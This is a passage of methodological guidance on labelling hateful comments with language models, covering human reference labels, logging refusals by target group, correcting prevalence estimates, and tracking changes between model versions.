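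Repeating the same prompt would have missed this. Agreement between repeated runs had a median kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.76 between different versions of the task and 0.54 with the human majority. A labelling study therefore needs to test more than whether the model answers:

1. **Collect human labels first.** Draw a random sample of a few hundred comments and have at least two people label each one. Add extra comments about any group that matters to the study, but keep them separate when estimating overall rates.
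2. **Pilot a plain prompt.** Define the category, list the allowed labels and send one comment at a time, without a persona or a ban on refusing.
3. **Log every outcome.** Record whether each call produced a label, a refusal, a blocked call or a format error, and which model answered. Count refusals separately for hateful and harmless comments and for each target group.
4. **Fix the actual cause.** Try a clearer definition or a fixed format for refusals, and ask the provider about blocked calls. Change one thing at a time and compare the labels on comments that the plain prompt already handled.
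5. **Check the labels against the human ones.** Calculate recall and the false-positive rate overall and for each group. Give the remaining refusals to a person instead of dropping them.
6. **Vary the design.** Run at least two reasonable versions of the task and, if possible, two models. Report the range of results.
7. **Report every change to the prompt.** Include the prompts that were abandoned, along with the model version, settings, label format and dates.

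The size of the pilot limits what it can show about refusals. If a model refuses none of *n* randomly chosen comments, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). With no refusals in 300 comments, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. If only 30 of those comments were hateful, the rate on hateful comments could be as high as about 10%.

The human labels also make it possible to correct a prevalence estimate:

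true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

For example, if a model labels 24% of comments hateful, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the corrected share is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. Recall and the false-positive rate must be measured with the same prompt on similar comments, and a small human-labelled sample will make the result imprecise.

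Changing the model version requires as much care as changing the prompt. In Kumar and colleagues' Reddit test, median recall fell from 63% with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 40% with the June version, although the prompts and comments were the same. Researchers running a study for months should regularly relabel a fixed set of comments to detect such changes.

When a researcher tries many prompts, the one that agrees best with the human labels does so partly by chance. The researcher should set aside some of the labelled comments at the start and use them only once, to test the final prompt.
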